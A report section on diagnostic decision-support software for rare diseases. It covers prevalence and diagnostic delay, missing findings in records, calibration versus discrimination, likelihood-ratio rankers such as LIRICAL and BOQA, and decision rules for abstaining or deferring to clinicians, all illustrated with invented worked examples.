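# Clinical decision support under uncertain or incomplete patient data, especially for rare diseases

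## Rare diseases, incomplete records and what a confident prediction means

Clinical decision support is software that uses information about a patient to help a clinician decide what to do next. Some of it checks drug doses or summarises guidelines, but this section is about software that proposes diagnoses. For common illnesses, developers have plenty of data from past patients to build and test it with, and a doctor will usually spot an implausible suggestion. Neither advantage holds for rare diseases, and the patient's record is often incomplete as well.

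### How rare, and how many

This report uses the European definition of a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, used the same threshold in a May 2025 resolution. HIFA's *Resolution on Rare Diseases officially adopted at the 78th World Health Assembly* quotes the resolution's figures of more than 7,000 known rare diseases and more than 300 million people affected. American law uses a looser definition that includes any disease with fewer than 200,000 patients in the country.

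Nobody has an exact count of rare diseases. *Rare disease facts*, from NORD, the main American patient organisation, puts the number at more than 10,000. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, found 6,172 in Orphanet, a European reference database, after excluding disease groups and subtypes to avoid double counting. They estimated that between 3.5% and 5.9% of people have a rare disease at any given time, or 263 to 446 million worldwide. This is probably an underestimate, because usable prevalence figures existed for only about two thirds of the relevant diseases and the estimate leaves out rare cancers and infections.

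The distribution matters more for software than the total. Of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million, while 149 diseases account for roughly 80% of the patients and about 390 account for more than 98%. The other 3,200 or so are ultra-rare, which here means a recorded prevalence below 1 in 100,000 (some authors use a threshold of one in a million). Testing a system on patients as they arrive will therefore mostly measure its performance on a few hundred diseases, while testing it on a single case of each disease will mostly measure its performance on the ultra-rare ones. The same software could perform well in the first test and poorly in the second.

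Rare diseases are often slow to diagnose, but the usual figure of "about five years" is a mean raised by a minority of very long waits. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in Europe with a confirmed diagnosis. The mean time from first symptom to diagnosis was 4.7 years and the median was nine months, with a quarter of patients waiting five years or more. Nearly all of the delay came after the first visit to a doctor. Some 73% of patients reported at least one misdiagnosis, counting cases where doctors dismissed the symptoms or called them psychological, and about half of those said they had received inappropriate care as a result.

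Respondents came partly through patient organisations and Facebook advertisements, so people with bad experiences may be over-represented. Cirillo, Duraccio and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* by using a regional registry in southern Italy. They found a mean delay of 3.4 years among 7,909 patients, 46% of whom waited more than a year. The newest survey, *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (July 2026), has only 115 respondents, of whom 37.4% waited three years or longer. All these figures include few patients who are still looking for a diagnosis.

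### How a patient reaches the software

A program never meets the patient. It gets a description, usually in one or more of four forms.

Doctors already write free text, such as histories, letters and discharge notes. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, can process these notes directly.

Hospitals keep coded records for billing and statistics, mostly using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers rare diseases poorly. *Pareto-principle in rare disease education* reports that only 153 of 454 of the more common rare diseases have a specific code in the German edition of ICD-10. Patients with one of the other 301 are recorded under a broader code, so a model trained on those codes has no separate label to learn for their disease. *ORPHAcodes use for the coding of rare diseases* reports that, in a trial across five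 European countries and regions, Orphanet's own codes described the disease more precisely than ICD-10 in 83.4% of cases.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary for symptoms, signs and test results. Its terms form a hierarchy. For example, an aortic aneurysm is a kind of cardiovascular abnormality, so a program can give partial credit when the patient's record has the general term and a disease description has the specific one. Curators have also used HPO terms to write disease profiles. The profile for Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, lists more than 50 findings. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports profiles for over 8,100 diseases. Phenotype rankers such as Exomiser and LIRICAL compare a patient's terms with these profiles and rank the diseases, or the genes behind them, by how well they match.

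Laboratory values are numbers with units and dates. Software can use them as they are or convert them into findings such as "low platelet count", which don't record how low the count was.

Researchers often bundle all this into a phenopacket, a standard computer file that describes one patient. *GA4GH Phenopackets* explains that only an identifier and some metadata are compulsory, while the findings, measurements and diagnosis are optional. A clinician can enter a finding as present or as looked for and absent, or can leave it out. The phenopackets that researchers use for testing are fairly full. The 4,917 cases in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* average 14 HPO terms each, but they come from published case reports, whose authors knew the diagnosis when they chose what to mention.

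Scoring the same patients at two points in their care shows how much missing information matters. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, built a system that combines the reasoning of several language models and tested its diagnoses on 8,567 cases. Its first-ranked diagnosis was correct in 65.5% of cases (Recall@1) when it had only what a doctor would have at the first visit, and in 88.4% when laboratory and imaging results were added. GPT-5, run for comparison, went from 57.1% to 81.0%. The added results raised Recall@1 by 23 to 24 percentage points, while the new system's lead over GPT-5 was 7 to 8 points.

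### Three kinds of doubt about one patient

A hypothetical 41-year-old man has had burning pain in his hands and feet for years. A urine test shows protein, and his record contains nothing else of use.

Nobody recorded whether the patient sweats normally or has small dark-red spots on his skin. Reduced sweating and such spots are typical of Fabry disease, an inherited disorder in which a fatty substance builds up in the cells. Finding the spots would make Fabry disease much more likely, while finding clear skin would make it somewhat less likely. A blank in the record could mean that a doctor found spots, found clear skin, or never looked. Asking the patient about sweating and looking at his skin would remove most of the doubt caused by these missing findings.

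If the doctor does ask and look but finds nothing unusual, burning feet and protein in the urine are still consistent with long-standing diabetes, amyloidosis (in which misfolded protein collects in the organs), or Fabry disease without the skin signs. Some men with exactly these findings would have one illness and some another. More training data would give a better estimate of the proportions, but it would not determine which illness this man has.

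Suppose instead that the patient has a disorder that doctors have described in only three families, and that appeared once or never in the model's training data. The model then has little basis for proposing it, but its output may still look confident. If the disorder is not on its list, a classifier that must divide 100% among the listed diseases may give Fabry disease 90% because it is the closest match.

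Diagnostic models can be less accurate on diseases they were not trained on. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 studies, describes MINT, a language model given extra training on rare-disease cases. In an external test, its Recall@1 was 47.6% for diseases in its training set and 7.0% for diseases outside it. A model that looked up information instead of receiving that training reached 13.8% on the unseen diseases.

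Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible randomness in observations and outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the model and its knowledge, which comes from limited data, a change in the kind of patient, or a wrongly specified model. The hundred men with identical findings are an example of the first, and the disorder from three families is an example of the second.

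Unrecorded findings are hard to classify as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. If we treat the record as fixed, the uncertainty they cause is aleatoric, or irreducible, because no improvement to the model will supply the missing finding. But a doctor can supply it, so it is wrong to call the uncertainty irreducible. For clinical purposes, it seems more useful to ask whether another examination, a better model, or neither would reduce the uncertainty.

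### What the software can return

The same doubt can reach the doctor in several forms, or get lost on the way. The figures below are invented, like the patient.

| Form of output | For the man with burning feet | What the doctor learns about the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Fabry disease | Nothing |
| Ranked list | 1. Fabry disease, 2. diabetes, 3. amyloidosis | There are rivals, but not how close they are |
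| Probability | Fabry 45%, diabetes 35%, amyloidosis 15%, other 5% | How close they are, if the figures are honest |
| Prediction set | Fabry disease, diabetes or amyloidosis | A longer list means more doubt; the method aims to include the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, say 90% |
| Question | Does he sweat normally? | Which missing finding would help |
| Deferral | No diagnosis; refer to a geneticist | The software should not settle this case |

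The traditional form is the ranked list, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Real systems combine forms. Chen and colleagues' system produces a risk score at the first visit, then a ranked list with the tests that would confirm it. Abstention means withholding an answer, and deferral is abstention that hands the case to a clinician.

When a user asks a language model how sure it is, the model generates a figure such as "90% confident" in the same way that it generates the rest of its text. This figure need not match any probability that the model computed.

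### Calibration and discrimination

Each of these figures can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. A figure is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out right. Discrimination is how well the figure separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level.

Suppose a system proposes one diagnosis for each of ten patients, and four are right. The answers come with two different confidence scores.

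| | The 4 right answers | The 6 wrong answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 40% each | 40% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 95% each | 85% each | 0.53 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer a 40% chance of being right and 40% of them are, but it is useless for deciding which patients need a second look. Score B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but all six of the answers it scores at 85% are wrong, so a doctor who took that figure at face value would be misled.

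Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the first property. One sorts the cases into bins by confidence, for instance 80–90% and 90–100%, and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, a_b is the accuracy in the bin and c_b is its average confidence. For score B, ECE is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.53. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence is 89%, accuracy is 40%, and ECE falls to 0.49 for the same predictions.

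AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the second property. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Four right and six wrong answers make 24 pairs. Score B ranks the right answer higher in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. Score A ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If score B gave one of the right answers 80% instead of 95%, that answer would rank below all six wrong ones, and the AUROC would drop to 18/24, or 0.75.

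Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking by risk, because one can adjust the confidence scores without reordering them, but this adjustment does not improve the ranking. Hossain and colleagues added a software layer to existing models and cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.23 to 0.33 on medical exam questions, yet their measure of how well confidence ranked the answers by risk did not improve.

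Some studies also use AUROC for a different pair of groups. The 0.917 that Chen and colleagues report for their screening module measures how well it separates patients with a rare disease from patients without one. It does not directly measure how well the module separates its own right diagnoses from its wrong ones. It also does not show how many alarms would be false in an ordinary practice, where rare diseases make up a much smaller share of patients than the 27% in their dataset.

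ECE can hide errors on the rarest diseases because it is an average over cases. Suppose 980 of 1,000 patients have the more common rare diseases and get perfectly calibrated scores, while the other 20 have ultra-rare diseases and each get a wrong answer at 90% confidence. Those 20 errors raise the ECE from 0 to 0.018, which most readers would consider excellent. Checking the ultra-rare patients separately would expose the problem, but 20 patients spread over 20 diseases are too few to show whether 90% confidence is justified for any one disease. Trust in a confident prediction about such a disease therefore rests on results from patients with other diseases.

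### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has two meanings in the literature. Papers on abstention, including Hossain and colleagues', use it for the share of cases that a system answers, while papers on prediction sets use it for the share of cases in which the set contains the true diagnosis. "90% coverage" can therefore describe a system that gives no answer for one patient in ten, or one that omits the true disease from its list for one patient in ten. Here, coverage always has the second meaning. The share of cases a system answers is its answer rate, and its accuracy on those cases is its selective accuracy.

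The evidence on how well software handles rare diseases and incomplete patient data starts with mathematical arguments, hospital records, solved cases and controlled tests of models, followed by experiments with clinicians, observations from clinics, and official rules.

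## Probability arguments about rare diagnoses and unrecorded findings

### Why most alarms for a rare disease are false

Suppose a program looks for a disease that affects 1 person in 50,000. It flags 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't (a specificity of 99%). Among 5 million people, 100 have the disease and the program flags 90 of them. It also flags 49,999 of the other 4,999,900. Only 90 of the 50,089 people flagged have the disease, or about 1 in 557.

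With p for the prevalence, s for the sensitivity and c for the specificity, the chance that an alarm is true is

P(disease | alarm) = s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate 1 − c would have to fall to about s × p, which here means a specificity of 99.998%.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of disease 90-fold, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 557. Doing 557 follow-up tests for each patient found may be worthwhile if the test is a cheap blood test, but probably not if it is a biopsy.

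The same program's alarms are correct much more often in a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 200 has the disease. Of 20,000 patients there, 100 have the disease and the program flags 90 of them. It also flags 199 of the 19,900 who do not have it, so 90 of its 289 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

Even the 31% may be too high. Barton and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, point out that sensitivity and specificity also depend on the group of patients. People in a specialist clinic who don't have the disease often have something that resembles it, so false alarms are probably more common there. If specificity fell to 95%, the 31% would drop to 8%.

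Software for rare diseases also has to check each patient for thousands of diseases. A program that classified each of 7,000 diseases as present or absent, with 99% specificity for each, would produce about 70 false alarms per patient.

### Likelihood ratios, and what a blank is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how far one finding should shift a diagnosis. It is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of people without the disease who have it. If the findings are independent of each other, both among people with the disease and among people without it, one can multiply the ratios:

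odds after the findings = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

Suppose a hypothetical metabolic disorder has prior odds of 1 to 50,000. The likelihood ratio is 40 for muscle weakness, 25 for early cataracts and 10 for an enlarged liver. If a patient has the weakness and the cataracts, the odds that the patient has the disorder still depend on what the record contains about the liver.

| Liver | Ratio | Odds of the disorder | Probability |
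|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as enlarged | 10 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 17% |
| Nothing recorded | 1 | 1,000 to 50,000 | 2% |
| Recorded as normal | 0.1 | 100 to 50,000 | 0.2% |

The ratios of 10 and 0.1 both follow if about 91% of patients with the disorder and 9% of everyone else have an enlarged liver.

The 2% is a weighted average of the other two probabilities. About 11% of people with the weakness and the cataracts would have an enlarged liver, and their chance of the disorder would be 17%. The other 89% would have a 0.2% chance. Examining the patient's liver would change the probability to 17% or 0.2%, but until then 2% is the best estimate.

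Software that treats the blank as "normal" gives a probability of 0.2%. This can easily happen by accident, for instance when a database stores findings as 1 or 0 and fills the gaps with 0. If the patient's liver is enlarged, this probability is more than 80 times too low.

### How LIRICAL calculates a probability

*Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm* (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020) describes LIRICAL, which is designed to use likelihood ratios to give each disease a probability as well as a rank. The calculation has five steps.

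1. Every disease starts with the same prior probability, 1/N, where N is the number of diseases in the HPO database. In September 2019 N was 7,623.
2. For each of the patient's HPO terms, LIRICAL looks up how often patients with the disease have that finding. Seizures, for example, occurred in 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1, or about 4%. If the profile lists a finding without a frequency, LIRICAL assumes 100%.
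3. It divides this by the finding's average frequency across all the diseases in the database. If 13 of the 7,622 other diseases always cause a finding, and no others do, its background frequency is 0.17%. A disease that always causes it then gets a ratio of about 586.
4. If the patient's DNA sequence is available, LIRICAL adds a ratio for the gene behind the disease. The ratio is high when the patient has a variant that looks harmful in a gene where such variants are rare in the population.
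5. It multiplies all the ratios into a combined ratio LR and converts that into a post-test probability, p × LR / [(1 − p) + p × LR], where p is the prior.

Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with a published patient who had ataxia-pancytopenia syndrome, a disorder of movement and blood cells. They entered five genuine findings, one irrelevant finding (severe short-sightedness) and simulated DNA data. The combined ratio of about 4.4 million and the prior of 1 in 7,623 give odds of about 579 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%.

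A patient's term often doesn't match the profile exactly. LIRICAL's documentation gives an example ratio for each kind of match.

| Patient's term compared with the profile | Frequency that LIRICAL uses | Example ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The recorded frequency | 84.8 |
| More general | The highest frequency among the profile's more specific terms | 29.8 |
| One level more specific | The profile's frequency divided by the number of terms at that level | 32.6 |
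| Related through a broader term | The broader term's frequency, with the ratio never below 0.01 | 0.127 |
| Unrelated | None; the ratio is fixed | 0.01 |

The calculation ignores findings that the user doesn't enter, which is equivalent to giving them a ratio of 1. The user can also enter a finding as excluded (looked for and absent). Excluding a finding that the disease profile doesn't mention has little effect on the result. In the documentation's example, the ratio is 1.008.

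When a disease profile explicitly lists a finding as absent, the calculation uses fixed ratios. A displaced lens, for example, is typical of Marfan syndrome but does not occur in the similar Loeys-Dietz syndrome. Finding a displaced lens divides the odds of Loeys-Dietz by 1,000, and confirming that the lenses are in place multiplies them by 1,000. The 2019 database contained only 921 such entries. The documentation also assigns the ratio of 0.001 to findings "excluded in query and present in disease", although the text beside that label describes the reverse case.

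The factor of 1,000 is a constant that the developers chose, not a real likelihood ratio. If 1% of other patients have a displaced lens, normal lenses should raise the odds of Loeys-Dietz by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Most of the effect should come from lowering the odds of Marfan syndrome. Robinson and colleagues found ten cases in which an excluded finding supported the right diagnosis over a competing one. Including the finding raised the mean post-test probability of the right diagnosis from 72.6% to 98.9%. In one example, leaving it out cut the probability from 92.4% to 1.2%, an almost exactly 1,000-fold change in the odds. The experiment shows that excluded findings can decide between two closely ranked diagnoses, but the size of the effect comes from the chosen constant.

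### LIRICAL's original test

Robinson and colleagues tested LIRICAL on 384 published case reports covering 262 diseases. The median case listed nine findings as present and none as ruled out. Without DNA data, LIRICAL put the right diagnosis in its top three in 43.7% of cases, against 35.3% for Phenomizer, an earlier ranker that scores each profile by its similarity to the patient's terms. With simulated DNA data, LIRICAL put the right gene first in 80.7% of cases, against 77.3% for Exomiser. On 116 solved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, Exomiser did better, at 64.6% against 60.3% for LIRICAL.

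LIRICAL lost less accuracy than Exomiser when DNA data were incomplete. In a recessive disease both copies of a gene are faulty, but sequencing sometimes detects only one fault. When the researchers deleted one fault from each of 221 recessive cases, the share in which LIRICAL ranked the correct gene first fell from 84.6% to 62.0%, while Exomiser's share fell from 71.0% to 20.1%. Vaguer descriptions had a smaller effect on LIRICAL. The mean post-test probability of the right diagnosis dropped from 67% to 50% when the researchers added two random findings to each case and made the original ones two levels more general.

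LIRICAL calculates each disease's percentage separately, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. In a simulated case of Marfan syndrome, it gave Marfan syndrome 100% and Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome, which involves the same gene, 99%, even though the combined ratio for Marfan syndrome was about 6,400 times higher. If the patient has just one of the two diseases and both start out equally likely, Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome should get about 0.02%. One advantage of separate percentages is that every candidate can score low when no disease in the database fits.

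### Which prior to use

LIRICAL's background frequencies are calculated as if every patient had some genetic disease. This is tolerable in a genetics service, but in general practice the most likely explanation for most findings is a common illness, which the calculation leaves out. The equal priors also affect the result. With a prior of 1 in 7,623, the three findings of the invented disorder would give a probability of 57% instead of 17%.

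In *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024) extended LIRICAL so that a clinician can raise the prior probability of a group of diseases. An adjustment of size *a* multiplies each prior in the group by roughly 1 + *a*, so with 8,297 diseases and *a* = 5, each rises from 0.012% to 0.072%. In 787 published cases, the average rank of the correct diagnosis improved at every setting they tried.

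That result was almost inevitable, because Beckwith and colleagues always boosted a group that contained the right disease. A boost leaves the order within the group unchanged and moves all its members up relative to everything else. They acknowledge that a clinician who suspects the wrong group could push the right disease down the list, and they suggest trying several settings, including zero.

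One could instead use each disease's actual prevalence. Roucoux and Jodogne, in *Clinical Diagnosis of Rare Diseases using Leaky Noisy-OR Bayesian Networks*, took their priors from Orphanet and ran their program on LIRICAL's 384 cases. In their model several diseases can be present at once, and each can cause a finding independently:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ is the chance that the first disease present causes the finding, p₂ is the chance that another disease does, and λ covers causes outside the model. The program put the right diagnosis in its top three in 56.2% of cases, compared with 43.7% for LIRICAL without DNA data. The higher accuracy may not be due to the priors, since the program also uses a different model and disease profiles that are six years newer.

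Many diseases have no prevalence figure to use. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with patient records covering 780 diseases and found that Orphanet documents a prevalence class for only 372. For the rest, any prior is a guess. Even a correct prevalence describes the general population, whereas the clinician needs the disease's share among patients who reach the clinic.

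### BOQA and findings that the doctor missed

A likelihood ratio of 1 for a blank is right only if the blank carries no information. Doctors are more likely to record an abnormality than its absence, so a blank often suggests that the finding is absent. Studies of missing laboratory values in hospital records offer evidence about how strong this effect is, but one can work out its consequences without them.

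Some of LIRICAL's developers had already built this into the Bayesian Ontology Query Algorithm (BOQA, 2012). Robinson, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *System and Method for Conducting Processor-Assisted Indexing and Searching*, describe the approach in a patent. Each finding appears twice in the model, once as the patient's true state and once as what the doctor entered. The disease determines the true state, with a probability f that comes from its profile. Two error rates then link the true state to the entry:

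- The false-positive rate α is the chance that the doctor enters a finding that the disease didn't cause, either by mistake or because the patient has a second problem.
- The false-negative rate β is the chance that the patient has the finding but the doctor doesn't enter it.

An entry is either on or off. "Off" covers both a doctor who looked and found nothing and a blood test whose result hasn't come back, although the patent mentions a separate "unknown" state as an option. For a patient with the disease, the chance that an entry is off is

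P(off | disease) = (1 − f) × (1 − α) + f × β

For the invented disorder, with α set to zero, the value of a blank about the liver depends on β as follows.

| Chance that an enlarged liver goes unrecorded (β) | Ratio for a blank | Probability of the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.57 | 1.1% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.0% |

Reading a blank as "absent" and ignoring it are thus the two ends of one scale, and most real records probably lie between them. Choosing β is difficult. By default, BOQA applies the same β to every finding, though a doctor will rarely fail to record a seizure and may easily overlook a faint rash. In the patent's version, a user can also set β for a single finding. A doctor who has examined the liver could set it to zero for a liver finding, so that "off" means "normal".

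BOQA also uses the hierarchy of terms. If a broad finding is off, all the narrower findings below it are off too, and the model counts this as one miss instead of several.

The choice between LIRICAL's approach and BOQA's matters most when few findings are recorded. In BOQA, with β at 50%, each typical finding missing from the record multiplies the odds by about 0.57, so ten missing findings in unrelated parts of the body would cut the odds by a factor of about 270. This correction is sensible if the doctor looked for those findings, but if nobody looked, it unfairly penalises diseases with long, well-researched profiles. LIRICAL has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalise a disease with 50 listed findings when the patient's record mentions only two of them.

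### Overlapping findings and tiny samples

LIRICAL multiplies the likelihood ratios of a patient's findings as if the findings were independent, and often they aren't. In the ataxia-pancytopenia example, dysmetria (misjudging the distance of a movement) has a ratio of about 71 and shrinkage of the cerebellum has a ratio of about 32, so together they multiply the odds by nearly 2,300. But damage to the cerebellum causes dysmetria, whatever disease is responsible. A patient with one finding is therefore likely to have the other, and multiplying the two ratios counts part of the evidence twice.

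In the extreme case, where everyone with early cataracts also has an enlarged liver, the liver finding adds no information. The correct probability for the invented disorder is then 2%, but multiplication gives 17%. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (2022) lists such overlap among the known problems of Bayesian diagnostic networks, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2019) modified the method to allow for it in *Enhancing ontology-driven diagnostic reasoning with a symptom-dependency-aware Naïve Bayes classifier*. Overlap probably distorts the probabilities more than the ranking, because double counting favors all the rival diseases that cause the same cluster of findings.

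The frequencies in the profiles are a bigger worry for ultra-rare diseases. The profile of Meckel syndrome type 7 lists patent ductus arteriosus, a heart defect, in two of seven patients. That gives an estimate of 29%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 71%, so the likelihood ratio could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

Small samples make absent findings particularly hard to use. If a finding's true frequency in a disease is 99% but the profile lists it as 90%, the likelihood ratio for its presence is off by only a tenth. The ratio for its absence is off tenfold, because it depends on the share of patients without the finding, which is 1% rather than 10%. Seven patients who all have a finding are compatible with any true frequency from 59% to 100%. A program that sets the frequency at 100% on that evidence would rule out the disease in any patient who lacks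 the finding.

LIRICAL adds to the problem by assuming that a finding with no recorded frequency occurs in 100% of patients. If three such findings each occur in only 30% of patients, this default inflates the combined ratio 37-fold. Better disease profiles should help, and *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* (2023) reports that they improved matching for those diseases. But for a disorder with only a few published patients, there may be no more data to curate.

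### Checking the probabilities against real patients

Arithmetic can show what follows from a prior and a set of frequencies, but not whether those numbers are right or whether doctors leave findings unrecorded in the way a model assumes. Checking these assumptions requires comparing the resulting probabilities with what patients turn out to have.

The published tests only partly check whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Robinson and colleagues report that LIRICAL gave the right diagnosis a mean post-test probability of 67%, but that average leaves out any wrong diagnoses LIRICAL rated just as highly, so it doesn't establish calibration. Roucoux and Jodogne report that the right diagnosis received a probability of at least 90% in 45.9% of cases, and this figure has the same limitation.

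Low probabilities also call for caution. In LIRICAL's original test, 97 of the 384 correct diagnoses scored 5% or less, even with DNA data. The study of autoinflammatory diseases used a 5% threshold in LIRICAL, which would have excluded about a quarter of the correct diagnoses in the original test.

Clinicians have nevertheless used these figures as evidence. *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities* describes a patient with a variant of uncertain significance in the gene *ARID1B*. LIRICAL ranked that gene first with a post-test probability of 96%, and the paper cites this as further evidence that the variant causes disease. But LIRICAL's figure already includes a prediction of how harmful the variant is, so a laboratory that adds the 96% to its own assessment of the same prediction counts that evidence twice.

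Directly checking the probability for a single rare disease would require a very large population. For the invented disorder, a probability of 17% means that one in six people with all three findings has it. Only 1 person in 50,000 has the disorder, so at most about 1 in 8,300 can have all three findings. Finding 100 such people would take a population of more than 830,000 with complete records, and the observed share with the disorder would still have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

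## Mathematical results on abstention and prediction sets

In doubtful cases, software that assigns a probability to each diagnosis can be set to withhold its answer or to return a list long enough to contain the true diagnosis most of the time. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees, which are weakest for the rarest diseases.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for withholding answers. The software should answer only if the expected cost of an error is below the cost of abstaining. If q is the probability of the leading diagnosis, E the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of abstaining, it should answer when

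(1 − q) × E < A, which is the same as q > 1 − A/E

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs €20,000 in needless tests and treatment, while abstaining costs €2,000 for a referral to a geneticist. The threshold is then 1 − 2,000/20,000, or 90%. The hypothetical man with burning feet had a 45% chance of Fabry disease, so answering "Fabry disease" would cost 0.55 × €20,000 = €11,000 on average, and the software should abstain. If a doctor then found the typical skin spots and the probability rose to 95%, the average cost of answering would fall to €1,000, less than the referral.

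The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities mainly near its threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The threshold is then 80%, so the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

A single threshold isn't enough when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the software estimates a 93% chance that a patient has diabetes and a 7% chance that the patient has Fabry disease. With the costs above, it should answer "diabetes". But if overlooking Fabry disease costs €40,000 because treatment starts years late, the expected cost of that answer is 0.07 × €40,000 = €2,800, and a referral is cheaper. The general form of the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* covers this case by comparing the expected cost of the best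 available answer with the cost of abstaining.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the abstention rates at different thresholds, without knowing any patient's true diagnosis. If raising the threshold from 90% to 92% makes the software abstain on 100 more patients, one would expect about 9 of the answers it gave those patients at the 90% threshold to be wrong. If follow-up finds that 40 were wrong, the software's probabilities were badly off.

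*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the software reports a 95% probability for an ultra-rare disease but is right in only 30% of such cases. Answering then costs €14,000 on average, instead of the €1,000 that the stated probability implies. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

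Setting a separate threshold for each disease has two weaknesses when the diseases are rare. Each threshold requires enough cases of that disease, and the software can only apply the threshold of the disease it proposes. If it mistakes an unfamiliar disorder for Fabry disease, it applies the threshold for Fabry disease.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule does not account for how accurate the clinician will be on the cases the software defers. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds this factor. If all errors are equally serious, the software should defer whenever m, the probability that the clinician diagnoses this patient correctly, is at least q. Chow's rule is the special case in which every deferral carries the same fixed penalty.

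A clinician's time also costs something. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the rule for a second decision-maker with a cost, which is to defer if the expected drop in errors exceeds the cost of asking:

m − q > k

Here k is the loss from asking as a fraction of the loss from an error. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. In this invented example, k is 5% and Chow's threshold is 90%.

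| | Software right (q) | Geneticist right (m) | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 60% | 50% | Abstain | Answer |
| Patient 2 | 92% | 99% | Answer | Defer |

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also makes the general point that deferral is useful only to the extent that the expert does better than the model. But the basic rule assumes that either the software or the clinician must settle the case now. It doesn't offer the option of another test, which may be the sensible choice for patient 1, where both are likely to be wrong.

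Mozannar and Sontag allow the clinician to have information that the model lacks. This suits incomplete records, because a doctor can look at the patient's skin when the record doesn't mention it. The only fact about the clinician that the rule uses is how often they are right about patients with similar records.

To learn when to defer, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. The model gives every option a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. For each training case, the training procedure tries to minimise

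loss = −log(score of the true diagnosis) − w × log(score of "defer")

where w is 1 if the clinician was right about that case and 0 otherwise. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a diagnosis with true probability η ends up with a score of η/(1 + m), and "defer" ends up with m/(1 + m). Choosing the option with the highest score is therefore the same as comparing m with the probability of the best diagnosis.

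Training this way requires cases that record both the true diagnosis and the clinician's own answer. For a disorder known in three families, almost no such cases will exist, so the estimate of m has to come from patients with other diseases. The estimate can also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time by replacing m with the clinician's current chance of being right. This could matter for a geneticist who has just seen a first case of a disorder and will recognise the next one more easily.

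The theory has had little testing on real doctors' answers. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read for 14 findings. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Standard learning to defer also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for the method to learn a useful pattern.

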